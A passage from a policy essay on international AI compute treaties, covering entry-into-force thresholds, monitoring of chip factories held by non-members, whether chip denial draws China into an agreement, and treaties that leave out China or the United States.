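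The middle-power treaty goes to the other extreme. Its 20% thresholds for GDP and population ensure that no small group has to face the superpowers alone, but these are poor measures of control over AI. The European Union and India could together just about meet both thresholds, and the treaty would then cover ASML's lithography machines but not Taiwan's chip factories or South Korea's memory. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together stop nearly all new AI chips, but they have only about 7% of world GDP and less than 3% of the population.

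If a treaty took effect once states with 90% of the world's computing power had joined, it would need the United States but not China, which has only about 8% by the estimates used earlier.

It would make more sense to base the condition on which states are still outside the agreement. A hard cap could take effect once no non-party has enough chips to complete a training run at the cap within a year. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, that is about 8,000 H100-equivalents. China has roughly 400 times as many, so the cap could not take effect without China, but a haven with a few hundred chips could not delay it. The condition would also apply automatically to any other state that became a serious contender.

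This rule doesn't work for very low caps. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the limit for outsiders would be about 80 chips, which many states would exceed. An agreement that strict can't wait for all of them to join, so it has to rely on enforcement.

The agreement needs a separate condition for chip suppliers, because denial has gaps if any of them is missing. Taiwan is the difficult case, because China would object to it ratifying as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could accept chip inspections in the same way.

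Less demanding measures don't need to wait for any of this. Scher and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which the United States and China first set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. They would later negotiate a cap while testing ways to verify it. Notification is useful even if several important states haven't joined, because reporting a training run doesn't cause a member to fall behind.

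### Watching an outsider's factories

If members' response depends on an outsider's growth, they have to measure that growth. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to follow every AI chip inside the coalition from the factory to the data center. For outsiders, the draft only encourages members to gather intelligence and help one another do it. They reason that governments would watch a dangerous rival anyway.

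Large data centers are fairly easy to spot because they need big power lines and give off a lot of heat, but a satellite can't always show what is inside a building. Aluminum smelters use about as much electricity as large data centers. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure none is a disguised data center, but a country outside the agreement would not let them in.

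Chip factories are just as visible, but their output is hard to estimate. Recent estimates of SMIC's capacity for advanced chips range from about 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month. If the outsider's production doubles every year, the gap between those estimates equals about 14 months of growth, which is longer than either notice period. Members would have to plan around the higher estimate and accept that they will sometimes react to growth that hasn't happened.

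Denying a country chipmaking equipment can make it harder to know what its factories are doing. Suppliers know how many machines and spare parts they have shipped, and their engineers see inside the factories they service. After a complete cutoff, most of that information stops coming in. Members will probably still want the cutoff, since the machines matter more than the information, but they should collect as much information as they can before it starts. They could also let suppliers keep servicing some older machines under license, partly to see what the factories using them are doing.

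### Whether denial makes a major power more willing to join

Scher and colleagues hope that barring outsiders from buying AI chips will persuade states to join the agreement. Members may own and make the chips under supervision, while outsiders also risk an attack if they build dangerous AI. This gives a state that has to import its chips a strong reason to join.

Access to chips could also give China a reason to join an agreement. Belfield notes that American controls already deny China advanced chips, so Beijing would see an agreement that offered a way to get them as an improvement. American policy has loosened since he wrote that, but Chinese developers still complain about shortages.

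The offer of chips for joining is worth less to a country that can make its own. Suppose a holdout wants 10 million H100-equivalents a year. If it makes one million, joining could bring it nine million more. Once it makes six million, joining could bring only four million. Being denied chips gives the holdout a reason to build its own factories, so the offer loses value over time. Beijing has already left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong to protect Huawei's market.

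A strict cap also makes extra chips less useful. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a country with a million extra chips could run existing models for more people, which has economic value, but it could not use the chips to train better models. A government that wants frontier AI for its military would therefore gain very little from them.

Chipmaking machines would tempt China more, but Scher and colleagues don't promise them. Under their draft, every transfer of these machines needs the whole council's approval, even when the buyer is a member. The United States could therefore keep blocking EUV machines after China joined, on the grounds that China might later withdraw. This seems right for safety, but it takes away the best offer suppliers could make.

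A holdout would also have to believe that the supply will last. In 2025, Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 and then allowed it again within a few months, so Beijing has reason to doubt a long-term promise. It might help if suppliers delivered chips that work only while several members keep renewing a license, so that no single government could cut them off. But Chinese regulators have raised security concerns about the H20, and they would probably dislike a chip that needs foreign permission to run.

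Chip controls can also look like an attempt to win the AI race. According to Belfield, a state that expects to lose a race to advanced AI can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten the leader with anything from cyberattacks to military strikes. Chip controls alone don't determine which it chooses. If the United States restricts China's chips while building stronger AI as fast as it can, Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants dominance and has no interest in negotiating.

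A limit on the United States might persuade China. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from both countries must approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts, so each country could veto the other's large runs. A government afraid of losing the AI race would probably value that veto more than any number of chips.

Denying chips very likely makes small states more willing to join an agreement. With a major power, it probably helps a little if it comes early, while the shortage still hurts, and if the country denying the chips accepts the same limits. If that country doesn't accept them, denial seems more likely to make a major power build its own chip factories than sign a treaty.

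### An agreement without China

The best argument for leaving China out is that an agreement could start much sooner. The United States and its partners are the main suppliers and already restrict some sales together. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members could then develop inspections and safety tests without giving Chinese inspectors access to sensitive sites. They could also keep chips away from havens, at least until Huawei has more to sell. China could join later, once the rules had proved workable.

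MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, has also argued that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. This argument is persuasive if only a small state stays out, but much weaker if China does, because the members would not control Huawei, SMIC or China's cloud companies.

The argument against an agreement without China depends on what the agreement requires. Reporting and testing slow members down only slightly, so they can accept these rules while China stays out. But if members stopped advancing, China would catch up in about 16 to 26 months, even if suppliers froze its stock of chips. That is enough time for a one-year pause, if members had a clear plan for using the year, but not for the halt of several decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

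Each strong new Chinese model would also lead companies in member states to demand an end to the limits, and that demand would be politically hard to answer. China would have little reason to adopt rules that its rivals had written without it and were already using to deny it chips.

An agreement without China should therefore avoid a permanent cap. It could require reporting, testing and better security, deny chips to havens, and perhaps include a pause with a fixed end date. It should also set out exactly what China would get by joining.

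### An agreement without the United States

Supporters of a middle-power treaty argue that waiting for the superpowers may take too long. Neither has agreed to stop, and each can point to the other as its reason. Middle powers would suffer from a disaster they had no part in causing. If nothing went wrong, they could still end up depending on whichever superpower won. A treaty among them would at least test whether inspections work and show how many states want limits. Its members would also have some leverage over Washington through the chip supply.

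The strongest outsider would be the United States, which has the most AI chips, and its developers would keep those chips even if suppliers cut them off. It could also pressure members of the agreement one at a time. The drafters suggest heavy penalties for members that give in, but these would make states more reluctant to join. Forethought would prefer that middle powers help the United States in return for a share of the benefits.

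Washington might accept a smaller demand, such as advance notice of large training runs. The treaty would have a better chance of limiting American AI if China joined it. The United States would then be the only major power outside, and it could no longer argue that stopping would let China win. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to side with China against the country that protects them from it. None of them seems likely to do so unless it feared American AI more than it feared Beijing.
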